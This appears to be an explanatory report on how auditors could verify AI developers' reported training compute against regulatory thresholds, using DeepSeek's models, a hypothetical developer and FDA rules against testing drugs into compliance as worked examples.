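The lineage gives a different total. DeepSeek trained R1 from the V3 base model, not from R1-Zero, which only supplied some of the example answers. Under the surviving-work rule, the total would therefore exclude R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours and include the 2,783,000 spent on V3's pre-training and extension to longer texts. With R1's own 41,000, the total is at most 2.82 million GPU-hours, or $5.65 million. It may be slightly lower because part of the 41,000 went into an intermediate model that also only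 wrote examples. Newspapers that gave R1's cost as $5.6 million were mistakenly using V3's figure, but they were within about 1% of this total. The $294,000 figure is too low by a factor of 19.

An auditor can find out whether training started from another model's weights by checking the launch configuration or comparing the two models' weights. Developers often have innocent reasons for counting compute only from that point, since the base model already has a published figure and engineers want to know what the new stage added.

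### Labels that depend on the result

#### A failed attempt becomes an experiment

If the reported figure excludes experiments, a developer could leave out a full-size run by abandoning it after a month and then filing it under experiments. In their study of Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues define failed runs partly by their very low performance, so a run can be put in that category only after its results are known. That's reasonable in a study of where compute went, but in a figure for a regulator, the same practice would make whether a run counts depend on how it turned out.

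The original configuration is better evidence of what the developer intended. It usually contains a learning-rate schedule, which often shows how long the run was supposed to last. V3's schedule held the rate constant until 10 trillion tokens, lowered it over the next 4.3 trillion and kept it low for the last 0.5 trillion. If a run with those settings had stopped at 5 trillion tokens, an auditor could see that about 10 trillion more were planned. Some schedules let the team decide later when to finish, so the auditor has to rely on the chip reservation or the project plan.

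The innocent explanation is that the team only wanted to test the cluster at full scale for a few days and copied the production settings because that was easiest. If so, the plan should mention a short test.

#### A successful experiment becomes the release

Sometimes an experiment goes well, and the team extends it and releases the result. The experiment is then an ancestor run of the released model, and all its compute belongs in the total, but the developer may count only the compute used from the day it promoted the experiment. The first job of the "new" run will have loaded an older checkpoint, and its token total may start well above zero. Often the run appears new only because a second team took over the work and opened another entry in the experiment tracker.

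Promotion can also make a notification late. The Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run starts, but the team may have thought the run was an ablation when it began. The auditor should ask when the team decided to extend the run, and look for a message or meeting note from that date.

#### One of several large runs appears alone

If a developer trains several candidates and reports only the winner, the scheduler should show other jobs with similar settings and chip time. Evaluation records are also useful, because somebody must have tested the losing models to pick the winner. But the other runs may have had a different purpose, such as measuring how much results vary with the random seed or producing a model for another product.

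Even a large model can account for a small share of compute. The larger models in DeepSeek's ablations had about 229 billion total parameters, but each took only about 2% of V3's pre-training compute. They were trained in pairs that differed in one design element.

### Work done outside the training run

#### Synthetic data, teachers and reward models

A developer can report its training run accurately and still leave out other models that did part of the work. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, contains a formula that keeps these contributions separate:

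**Compute = 6 × student size × training tokens + 2 × teacher size × training tokens + 2 × student size × generated tokens**

The middle term covers a form of distillation in which the teacher scores every piece of text the student trains on. This scoring can take more compute than training the student. If the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter teacher scored all 15 trillion tokens of the main run, the scoring would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the student. The formula has no term for training the teacher.

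Leaving out a teacher's compute can also distort a comparison between methods. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16.4 GPU-hours for a student trained by its Prep-OPD method and 18.8 and 36.9 for two alternatives. It states that these figures exclude teacher preparation, including the teacher's own reinforcement learning. Prep-OPD's lead over the closer alternative could disappear if its teacher needed more preparation.

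V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training are harder to interpret. DeepSeek collected 1.5 million training examples using an internal version of R1, specialised "expert" models and an older model, V2.5. It also trained a reward model from V3 checkpoints. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether the 5,000 hours include any of this work, but they probably don't include all of it. The expert models needed hundreds of reinforcement-learning steps. If R1-Zero's training took the roughly 8,000 steps that Epoch AI inferred, it averaged about 13 GPU-hours per step. At that rate, 400 steps would use up all 5,000 hours. The V3 experts may have needed less compute if their answers were shorter.

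Casper and colleagues use V3 as their example of the distillation loophole, because the $6 million excludes R1's training, which makes the project look far cheaper than it was. The later disclosure weakens that example. If the internal R1 took about as much extra compute as the 147,000 GPU-hours reported for the released one, including it would raise V3's total by only 5%. This is a guess, since DeepSeek hasn't identified the internal model, but the excluded experiments probably account for much more of the missing compute than the teacher does.

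To trace the compute that other models used in preparing training data, an auditor needs the data manifest and the request logs of the machines that ran those models. An entry may be missing only because the data team and the training team kept separate accounts, or because the developer bought the data from a supplier who didn't disclose how it was made.

#### Partners and earlier periods

Two companies can divide a project so that each reports only its own part. Casper and colleagues would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, so they couldn't stay below a threshold by passing a half-trained model between them. The partnership contract, invoices and the record of the delivered checkpoint would show the arrangement. Ownership also matters, because if Patel and colleagues are right that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share chips, an auditor who asked only for DeepSeek's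 hardware could get an incomplete list.

The partner may have good reasons for keeping its own account of the compute. It may have trained the checkpoint for its own product and already reported the compute, or it may refuse to share logs that contain other customers' work. The developer should then estimate the partner's share and explain the method, instead of entering zero.

Annual reports create a similar gap. If a developer generates synthetic text in November and starts training in February, the compute used to generate the text may appear in neither year's figure for the model. File dates in the data manifest would expose this. An accountant closing the books in December may not know that a later model will use the data, so the auditor should ask for a total by model as well as by year.

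### Runs whose records are gone

Researchers often lose records. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) covers about 25 training runs of models that read chemical diagrams. The surviving timing logs add up to about 318 hours. Including the early runs that nobody timed brings the total to an estimated 370–410 hours, so between 14% and 22% of the total is estimated.

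The training software saves the operation count in a separate field from the duration, so a run could lose one and keep the other. One of the largest runs has an operation count but no duration. The paper gives no utilisation figure because the number of chips had not been verified for all the runs. A range with an explanation of the gap is much more useful to an auditor than a single precise total that omits the early work without explanation.

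Checkpoint names are also easy to lose track of. In *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026), a language-model study on rented machines, some restarted jobs reused the names of earlier files. The researchers reconstructed the history from the step number inside each checkpoint. Their incident ledger also lists a run that ended when a provider's machine stopped and a final checkpoint they couldn't retrieve from another machine.

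When the developer's own records are missing, the cloud provider's bills and the scheduler's usage records may still show how long the chips were in use, but not what they were used for. The auditor should check whether the missing records fit a normal deletion schedule that affected every project equally. If only the records of large failed runs are missing, such a schedule doesn't explain the gap.

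### Labels written at launch

A label that a developer writes before a run starts is stronger evidence than one written afterwards, because it can't depend on how the run turns out. Suppose again that the invented developer trains three full-size models and releases the best. If it labels the runs after seeing the results, it can always call the best one the main run and the other two experiments, and argue for counting only the main run's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

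When the developer launches the three runs, it doesn't know which will turn out best. If it labels all three as candidates for release, 18.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP are on record. If it labels only one as a candidate and all three are equally promising, it has a one-in-three chance of picking the best. If it picks wrong, it has to release a run labeled an experiment, and the auditor will ask why that run was good enough to release and the official candidate wasn't. The same question arises if it labels all three as experiments. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a laboratory repeats a test until the product passes.

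Small research projects already make commitments like this. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* fixed its thresholds in writing before the main training began, and evaluated only final checkpoints so that nobody could pick a flattering one later. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) was limited to four training runs, and decided in advance that a run would count against that budget only after it passed a set of automatic checks. One check compared the settings with reference values and allowed differences only if the researchers listed each one with a reason.

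A developer could treat changes of label the same way. SmolLM3's first attempt would keep its original label, "main run", with a dated note that the team abandoned it after a trillion tokens because of a bug in the random seeds. The auditor could then see the plan and its outcome. The launch entry should also give the starting checkpoint, the planned number of tokens and chips, and the result that would lead to a release. Without those details, a developer could label every run an experiment and decide its purpose later.

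The label also needs an outside timestamp, such as a weekly hash sent to the regulator. Even a timestamped label is not enough to determine whether the compute counts, since a run launched as a candidate may still be exempt once it fails. The auditor should also ask about any large job in the scheduler's records that has no label.

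## How would an auditor work back from the released weights?

An auditor would start from the released weights, trace their history back through the checkpoints, and then account for everything else the developer's chips did in the same period. No single source sets out the whole procedure, so the seven steps below are a synthesis. The later steps borrow from *compute accounting*, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes. A data-centre operator would keep a register of its chips' activities, let inspectors check the entries, and then argue that too few unchecked chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

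1. Match the released weights to a registered checkpoint by hash.
2. Follow the parent links back, through any merges, to the first random weights.
3. Calculate each ancestor run's FLOP from its tokens and, separately, from its hardware time.
4. List every other job in the period and classify it, starting with the largest.
5. Reconcile all the chip time, dividing it among ancestor runs, side runs, inference, idle time and unassigned compute.
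6. Sample the excluded runs and look for weights or data that passed from them into the release.
7. Report a total under each counting rule, with a range.

Suppose an auditor tries this on the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model. The developer had 8,192 H100 chips for 60 days, or 11.8 million GPU-hours, and the auditor has already confirmed that total. The developer had trained its 400-billion-parameter model earlier, on another cluster. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

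Calculating the developer's "compute budget" first could save the auditor most of the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for the computing available to a customer, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the time and the utilisation. No single workload can exceed it. The invented developer's budget is 1.68 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer could have passed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on this cluster alone. With fewer than about 4,900 chips, it couldn't have, and the auditor would only need to check for weights and data from elsewhere.

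The auditor also needs the right documents. Erben and colleagues want providers to keep the cluster's specifications for each training phase, the utilisation figures, the estimation method, the training time and the model's architecture. These records are enough for the third step, but they don't include each run's parent or a list of other jobs.

### From the release back to the random seed

The developer converted the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for release, so the auditor repeats the conversion before comparing hashes. Rounding follows a fixed rule, so the hashes should match if the auditor uses the same software and file layout. The auditor should take the released files from the public download or the machines that serve customers, not from a folder the developer prepared for the audit.

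The auditor then looks up each checkpoint's parents in turn, counting shared history once, until every path ends at a recorded random seed. The invented release is an average of two branches, and both lead back to the last checkpoint of the main run. If the developer kept a checkpoint every 250 billion tokens, the main run adds 60 stretches of training. The auditor should replay the first stretch from its seed to check that the run didn't secretly start from the abandoned attempt. In other projects, a path may end at another company's model. The auditor then needs that company's compute figure, or an estimate from the model's published size and token count.

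Future hardware might automate this tracing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that attach a verifiable "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An auditor could follow the receipts back to the random starting weights and add them up to get the FLOP behind the final model. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of such hardware in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Because receipts are attached to data, they wouldn't cover an ablation whose result a researcher read off a graph.

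### Two estimates for each ancestor run

The auditor now calculates the compute of each ancestor run twice, once from its tokens and once from the scheduler's GPU-hours. The project's sample checkpoint entry recorded about 79,900 GPU-hours for 250 billion tokens. If all the ancestor runs kept that pace, the figures would be as follows.

| Ancestor run | From tokens (10²⁴ FLOP) | GPU-hours in the scheduler | From hardware (10²⁴ FLOP) |
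|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 6.3 | 4.79 million | 6.8 |
| Two averaged branches | 0.4 | 0.32 million | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.7 | 5.11 million | 7.3 |

The hardware estimate is 8% higher because it includes the time lost to restarts, which the auditor can check in the job records.

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The tenfold test would catch only crude under-reporting. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 8.3 × 10²⁴, a gap of only sixfold. Even a twofold gap is too large when the reported figure is 17% below the threshold. The twofold figure allows for outsiders having to guess some of the inputs, whereas an auditor with full job records should be able to explain nearly all of the difference.

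Erben and colleagues also recommend basing the final figure on the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which lies closer to the lower one. For 6.7 and 7.3 it gives 7.0, which is harmless. But if the estimates were 6.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.34 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean would be 8.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold even though one estimate is well above it. The auditor should therefore explain the gap before averaging.

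### Sorting the other jobs

Next, the auditor groups the other jobs in the 60 days into runs and classifies the runs, starting with the largest. At 40% utilisation, the abandoned attempt took 1.47 million GPU-hours, the synthetic text 1.12 million and the discarded branch 0.15 million. The ablations and sweeps together took 2.11 million. The rolled-back steps took another 0.22 million, but they are part of the main run's jobs, so the auditor has to use the step numbers to find them.

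A small research project has published an account of this kind. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) combines W&B run records with Slurm accounting records for models that predict fluorescent stains in microscope images.

| Recorded use | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Runs that ended cleanly | 15,123 |
| Crashed runs | 1,283 |
| Failed runs | 445 |
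| Runs still marked as running | 656 |
| Prediction jobs | 5,585 |

The paper gives a minimum total of about 23,100 hours, because some jobs could not be identified by name. Counting only the runs that ended cleanly would miss a third of that total. An auditor also can't use the "finished" label to pick out the runs that reached their training goal, because it means only that the logging program closed properly.

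#### Jobs that mix counted and exempt work

A developer may use the same chips to train a model, test it and generate text. Erben and colleagues warn that per-chip logs can't separate processes running in parallel, so hardware measurements are hard to use when a counting rule excludes particular techniques. The developer would have to run the excluded work on separate chips, which could slow communication during training. The researchers advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques.

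That advice is hard to follow. Their own suggested guidance leaves out discarded branches and synthetic data generation, and the Commission's rule has a longer list of exemptions. A workable approach is to split mixed jobs according to their token counts, which show how much of each kind of work took place, and use the hardware time as an upper limit on the total.

#### When to stop classifying

The auditor doesn't have to classify every run. The EU figure for the invented model is 8.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.68 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.18 million GPU-hours, below the threshold. Once the unclassified runs and unassigned time total less than that, counting all of them would still leave the model below the threshold.

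The last small runs will usually fit within that margin. In Moshi's logs, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute. If compute was divided as unevenly among the invented developer's ablations, the smaller ones would account for only about 0.23 million GPU-hours.

### Reconciling the cluster's time

The fifth step brings in the total that the auditor confirmed at the start:

**Unassigned compute = total GPU-hours − ancestor runs − side runs − inference − idle time**

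The developer's declared work on this cluster totals 1.39 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 9.8 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. That leaves 2.0 million of the 11.8 million GPU-hours, or 17%, unaccounted for. A remainder of that size isn't suspicious in itself, since jobs occupied only 83% and 85% of Meta's two research clusters.

But 2.0 million GPU-hours are enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Commission counted all of it, the EU total would rise from 8.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.12 × 10²⁵. The missing work could also be text generation rather than training. At the same utilisation, the 400-billion-parameter model could have generated another 3.6 trillion tokens in those GPU-hours. About 2.1 trillion tokens, including any discarded samples, would be enough to reach the threshold.

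An auditor can use ordinary records to reduce the remainder. Suppose the scheduler's records confirm the 5.11 million GPU-hours for the ancestor runs, including restarts. Suppose they also show that chips were idle or broken 5% of the time, and that 512 chips served customers throughout the 60 days.

| Use | Million GPU-hours, from declared FLOP | Million GPU-hours, after checking records |
|---|---|---|
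| Ancestor runs | 4.72 | 5.11 |
| Writing synthetic text | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Abandoned attempt, rollbacks, discarded branch | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Ablations and sweeps | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Inference for customers | not yet known | 0.74 |
| Idle or broken chips | not yet known | 0.59 |
| Unassigned | 2.00 | 0.28 |

The unassigned time could now account for at most 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which would bring the EU total to 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The auditor can accept that result only if the entries for idle time and inference are accurate.

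#### Idle chips

Someone with administrator access can start a program without going through the scheduler, whose records will then show the chips as idle. Electricity use is a good check on those records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests metering the power supply to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. Heim and colleagues point out that a working server draws considerably more power than an idle one, although power doesn't rise in proportion to the computing done. The meters can therefore confirm that chips were idle, but give only a rough idea of how much work busy chips did.

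#### Inference

Inference is harder to confirm because the chips are busy either way. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that has its own data centre and claims to use 80% of its compute for inference, when the entire facility is working on one large training run.

The invented developer's claim is much smaller, at 6% of the cluster. If the claim were false, the unassigned time would rise to 1.02 million GPU-hours, which would bring the EU total to 9.8 × 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation or 1.01 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

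Some methods can tell training from inference without access to the developer's code. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used measurements from each machine to distinguish AI workloads with 95% accuracy. But the researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves, and real ones would probably be more varied. A 5% error rate may also be too high for a report to a regulator. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses the electricity consumption of a whole site. It models a site with one large training run, then replaces that run with inference, which draws less power on average. Smaller training runs on the same site complicate the comparison because their power use rises and falls at similar rates.

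A developer could also disguise its training as inference, which Scher and Thiergart think might work if it trained 20% more slowly. They suggest that an inspector read the code once while measuring the chips' power use during real inference, then check later that the power use still matches. Another option is to limit the connections between small groups of chips, say 128 each, so that they can answer text requests but can't exchange the large amounts of data that training needs.

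None of these methods would expose hidden synthetic-data generation, because generating text is itself inference. To detect it, the auditor has to compare the number of tokens the serving machines produced with the number customers received. If the logs record 3 trillion tokens and customers were billed for 1 trillion, the developer needs to explain the other 2 trillion, which might have gone to internal testing or a free service.

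### How fast did the chips run?

The reconciliation depends heavily on the 40% utilisation figure. If the chips really ran faster, the declared work took less time and more is left over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses this formula:

**GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)**

It recommends assuming high utilisation, so that a developer can't gain hidden time by outperforming the inspectors' estimate. The table applies the formula to the invented project before the auditor has seen any records of idle time or inference.

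| Assumed utilisation | GPU-hours for the declared work | GPU-hours left over | FLOP the remainder could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 11.2 million | 0.6 million | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 9.8 million | 2.0 million | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 7.8 million | 4.0 million | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 60% | 6.5 million | 5.3 million | 1.13 × 10²⁵ |

Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models. At the top of that range, the invented developer would appear to have enough unaccounted compute to train a hidden model above the EU threshold, even if it had done nothing wrong. Assuming the top of the range may be an acceptable starting point between rival states, but it's too harsh for a company that can show its records.

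The auditor would do better to measure utilisation directly, by timing a few of the segments it replays to check the lineage, on the same type of chip and with the developer's production settings. The developer might have used faster code than it handed over, so the auditor should also ask why a team would have run slow code for two months if it had faster code.

Auditors need to check recomputation separately because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, developers could exploit the difference between the operations a training run requires and those the chips perform. Suppose the invented developer claims that its main run repeated the whole forward pass to save memory. If it had secretly stored the intermediate results instead, it would have had time for 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work, more than the 1.68 × 10²⁴ needed to reach the threshold. An auditor can replay a segment without recomputation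 to see whether the model fits in memory and how much faster it runs.

### Looking for links from the excluded runs

The auditor now has a list of runs that the EU figure leaves out, and has to test whether they really were side runs. The abandoned attempt and the discarded branch are large enough to examine directly. The auditor can sample the hundreds of smaller ablations.

A run can contribute to the release through its weights or the data it produced. To check the weights, the auditor compares the run's checkpoints with the ancestors' and searches the ancestors' configurations and logs for the run's file paths. To check the data, the auditor searches the release's data manifest for the checksums of files the run wrote. For example, an ablation might have produced answers that the data team later added to the training set.

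Choosing runs at random would mostly turn up tiny ones. A better method is to pick GPU-hours at random and examine whichever runs they fall in, so that a run with ten times the compute is ten times as likely to come up. The auditor can then calculate how many picks are enough. After setting aside the 0.28 million unassigned GPU-hours as if they all counted, it would take another 0.90 million to reach the threshold, or 43% of the ablations' time. If 43% of that time belonged to runs that should have counted, then

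**Chance of picking at least one of them in six tries = 1 − 0.57⁶ = 97%**

This assumes that the auditor recognises the link after finding the right run, which is more likely for a copied checkpoint than for rewritten text. The auditor can use the same sample to check whether people or AI agents judged the ablations, which also affects whether the Commission's exemption applies.

An auditor can also check whether the model's abilities fit its reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing benchmark results with that figure and investigating any model that does unusually well for its compute budget. The invented model would probably stand out, because it learnt from text written by a much larger teacher model. The Commission exempts the teacher's training, so a surprising score is a reason to look for missing links in the model's lineage but doesn't prove that the developer under-reported.

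### What the auditor reports

The final report should give a total under each rule, because the auditor has no authority to choose between them. Each total also needs an upper limit. The results below are for the invented project with a fresh start, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Recorded total | Upper limit | What the upper limit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving work | 6.7 | 7.3 | Lost time in the ancestor runs |
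| Contribution to capability (EU) | 8.3 | 9.8 | Lost time, rollbacks, the discarded branch and unassigned compute |
| Causal history | 44.3 | 45.8 | The same items |
| Whole project | 49.9 | 50.9 | Lost time and unassigned compute |

The upper limits assume that the chips computed at normal speed during all the lost and unassigned time. That is unlikely, so the true figure should be lower if the records are accurate. Even at its upper limit, the EU figure is 2% below the threshold. The auditor could conclude that the model is probably below the threshold, while stating that this depends on the idle and inference records and on the measured utilisation.

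The last two ranges are much less certain than they look, because they include 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training the 400-billion-parameter model on another cluster. A 30% error in that figure would be 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the invented model's EU total. The auditor should either audit the 400-billion-parameter model separately or mark its compute as unverified.

If a parent link is in doubt, the auditor should report a second set of totals instead of a wider range. For example, if the auditor can't rule out that the main run began from the abandoned attempt, the recorded EU total is either 8.3 × 10²⁴ or 1.04 × 10²⁵, and a figure halfway between them would be wrong either way.

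## How do drug regulators stop unwelcome test results from disappearing?

Drug regulators require manufacturers to keep the data from every test, including failures, and to find and document a cause before dismissing a failing result. Computer systems must log every change and deletion. These rules are meant to stop a laboratory from repeating a test until the product passes, then keeping only the passing result. A similar problem arises when a developer relabels a training run as an "experiment" after it fails.

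### Testing until something passes

Before a manufacturer releases a batch of a drug, its laboratory tests samples against a specification. For example, the tablets might have to contain 90–110% of the amount of active ingredient on the label. A result of 89% would be *out of specification*. The batch may be bad, but the analyst may also have diluted the sample wrongly, or the instrument may have malfunctioned, so a second test can be reasonable. But a laboratory can abuse retesting by repeating the test until it gets a pass and ignoring the failures, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls "testing into compliance".

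The practice lets bad batches through because measurements vary. The chance of at least one pass grows with each test, just as an auditor's chance of catching a false training segment grows with each replay. If a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and test errors are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tests and an 89% chance in ten. Someone who sees one pass and four failures would probably reject the batch, but someone who sees only the pass can't distinguish it from a good batch that passed first time.

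### What US regulations require

The main US rules are the current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) regulations, which set minimum standards for making drugs. A drug made in breach of them is legally "adulterated", even if the drug itself is fine.

Section 211.194 of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires laboratory records to include complete data from every test needed to show that a product meets its specification. The laboratory must keep every graph, chart and calculation, and the initials of whoever did the test. A second person must then check the original records for accuracy and completeness.

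Section 211.192 requires the quality control unit, the department that approves or rejects batches, to review all production records before release. If a batch fails a specification or there is any other unexplained discrepancy, the manufacturer must investigate, whether or not it has already shipped the batch. It must extend the investigation to other batches and products that could have the same fault, and record its conclusions in writing.

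A discrepancy can be in the quantity produced. Manufacturers must calculate how much product a batch should yield and set limits on how far the actual yield can differ. Suppose 100 kilograms of powder should make 500,000 tablets of 200 milligrams each, and the lower limit is 95%. If the batch yields 440,000 tablets, or 88%, the manufacturer has to explain the shortfall even if every tablet passes its tests.

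The laboratory must also record how much of each sample it received and, where appropriate, how much it used in each test. An inspector could use these entries to look for missing tests. If the laboratory received 100 tablets, used 40 in recorded tests and has 40 left, the other 20 may have gone into unrecorded tests.

For electronic records, the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. They must record when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and a change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it describes.

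### Barr Laboratories and the limits on retesting

None of these regulations limits retesting. A federal district judge in New Jersey had to work out a limit in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), when the government sought an injunction against Barr, a generic-drug manufacturer that the FDA had criticised after inspections in 1989, 1991 and 1992.

Barr had once disregarded a failing result if later tests passed. By the time of the case, its rule was to have two other analysts retest the same sample if the laboratory couldn't explain a failing chemical test. When both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average was within specification.

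With a limit of 90%, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass under this rule, because their average is 90.3. But the three results are close enough together to suggest a true value near 90, and there is no reason to think the 89 is wrong. Barr's own statistician testified that a company couldn't discard a failing result just because two retests of the same sample had passed.

The government wanted a much stricter rule, under which a single failing result would sink the batch unless the manufacturer could invalidate it. Judge Alfred Wolin thought this went too far, because an analyst's error can be real even when nobody can identify it. He took a middle course:

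- The laboratory must investigate a failing result before it retests, and put the investigation in writing.
- Its procedure must fix a point in advance at which testing ends. If the results are still unsatisfactory, it must reject the batch.
- It can't use an average to hide a failing result.
- It can't dismiss a chemical test result with an outlier test, a statistical method for spotting extreme values.
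- It can take a new sample from the batch only in limited circumstances, such as when there is evidence that the first was unrepresentative.

Wolin refused to set a number of retests, because the right number depends on the test and the product's history. But he ruled that a manufacturer couldn't justify releasing a batch when only half or two-thirds of its finished-product tests had passed, which made Barr's two-out-of-three rule unacceptable.

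The case also covered missing batches. Barr had reviewed past production to try to show that its manufacturing processes were reliable, but it left some batches out. Wolin accepted that a batch didn't belong in the review if it was made by a different process or ruined by an operator's mistake. But he put the burden on the manufacturer to explain every gap in the chronological series, so that a reader of the review can see that a batch is missing and check the reason.

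Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that Barr had to complete all its validation studies within a year. According to Pink Sheet, a later consent order also required Barr to report certain test results to the FDA for products it wanted to reintroduce. Barr had to report "inconclusive" results, as well as out-of-specification results unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error. Each report was due within three working days of finding the cause or 30 days of the original result, whichever came first, so Barr couldn't hold a result back by leaving the investigation open. The requirement lasted for two years after the FDA approved each product's validation.

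### How a laboratory investigates a failing result

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) turns these ideas into a procedure. It is guidance, so manufacturers can use another method if it satisfies the regulations.

1. The analyst checks the result before throwing away the test solutions, and reports a failure to the supervisor. If the analyst has spilled a sample or made some other obvious mistake, they document it immediately and stop. They shouldn't finish the test just to see how it comes out.
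2. The supervisor discusses the test with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and chemicals. They may run the same solution through the instrument again to see whether it malfunctioned.
3. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, the laboratory invalidates the result and a retest takes its place. The original data stay on file with an explanation.
4. If there is no clear evidence, the quality unit starts a full investigation, which covers production and sampling as well as the laboratory. It also checks whether the problem has happened before.
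5. Any retesting follows a written plan with a maximum number of tests. The laboratory can't change the number after seeing the results. The plan will often call for a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first.
6. The quality unit considers all the results and decides whether to release the batch.

The third step matters most because it is the only one that removes a result from the decision. The FDA allows removing a result only if someone observed and documented an event in the test that could reasonably have caused the failure. A later pass or an odd-looking result does not count as such an event. If the laboratory finds no error, it has to report the passing and failing results together.

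#### When a batch can still be released

A batch can still pass after one unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, the specification is 90–110%, the first result is 89.5%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, the production records show nothing unusual, and the batch's other test results are consistent with the retests. The quality unit might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong. All eight results remain in the record, so an inspector can judge whether that conclusion was sensible.

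A company that reported only an average would hide problems visible in the individual figures. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, and so do results of 80%, 85% and 105%. The first set tends to confirm that the batch is too weak, while the second suggests that the measurements are unreliable.

The manufacturer writes its own retesting plan and employs the people who apply it, so it could set a generous maximum number of retests. The FDA wants that number to rest on scientific principles, such as how much the test method varies, but gives no figure. Full reporting is probably the stronger protection. An inspector learns more from seven retests with every result on file than from two, and even a strict limit is little use if the laboratory can delete the failures.

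Even if the manufacturer rejects the batch, it still has to investigate, because other batches could have the same fault. If a failing batch of an approved drug has already reached the market, the manufacturer must alert the FDA within three working days, unless it shows in that time that the result was invalid.

### ALCOA

Regulators often summarise good record-keeping with the acronym ALCOA, which the FDA uses in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). The examples in the last column are illustrative.

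| Element | Meaning | How a laboratory could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person who did the work | Five analysts share one login |
| Legible | Other people can read it for as long as the company must keep it | A correction covers the original number |
| Contemporaneous | The person makes the record while doing the work | An analyst writes weights on scrap paper and copies them out later |
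| Original | The company keeps the first record or a true copy | It keeps a printout and deletes the data file |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | An analyst enters a weight that the balance never showed |

A later version, ALCOA+, adds *complete* (nothing is missing, including failed and repeated tests), *consistent* (the dates and sequence of events agree), *enduring* (the record will last as long as it is needed) and *available* (reviewers and inspectors can access it). Another later version, ALCOA++, adds *traceable* (a reader can follow the data and any changes back to their source).

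The most important addition here is "complete". An analyst could delete the record of a failing test, then make a record of a passing one that satisfies all five original elements. The FDA's guidance lists only those five, but it defines data integrity as completeness, consistency and accuracy, so its standard also covers the deleted record.

### Trial injections, deleted files and shared logins

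#### Tests disguised as preparation

Many drug tests use chromatography. The analyst injects a little of the sample into an instrument that separates its components, and a detector records a peak for each one. Software calculates the amount of each component from the size of its peak. Before testing the sample, the analyst normally injects a standard solution to check that the instrument is working.

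A dishonest analyst could abuse this check by injecting the actual sample and calling it a "test" or "equilibration" run. If the sample passes, they run the official test, and if it fails, they can try another sample and leave the first result in a folder that nobody reviews. The FDA treats this as testing into compliance, whatever the analyst calls the run. A laboratory that uses a real sample for the check must choose a well-characterised one from a different batch and follow a written procedure.

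An analyst could also watch the peaks appear and stop the instrument before it finished. So the FDA expects the software to save each injection, including aborted ones, as soon as it ends rather than after the whole set. The laboratory then has to investigate and justify every aborted injection.

The same data can give different results if an analyst changes how the software draws the baseline under a peak. When a laboratory reprocesses data, it must keep every result, not just the last. A printout from an instrument that produces such data can't adequately replace the data file, because a reviewer can't reprocess a printout to see what results other settings would have given.

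#### Who can change a record, and who checks

An audit trail is useful only if people can't switch it off or work under someone else's name. The FDA recommends that the system administrator, who can alter files and settings, be independent of the people responsible for the data. Analysts can't share logins for work that creates or changes records, because the audit trail would then show that someone deleted a file but not who did. A shared account is acceptable if it only lets people view data.

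The FDA also expects the people who review the rest of the record to read the audit trail, a task it compares to looking at the crossings-out on a sheet of paper. They should do this as often as they review the data, which in many cases means before the company releases the batch. Where the regulations don't set a frequency for reviewing the data, the company can choose one based on the risk.

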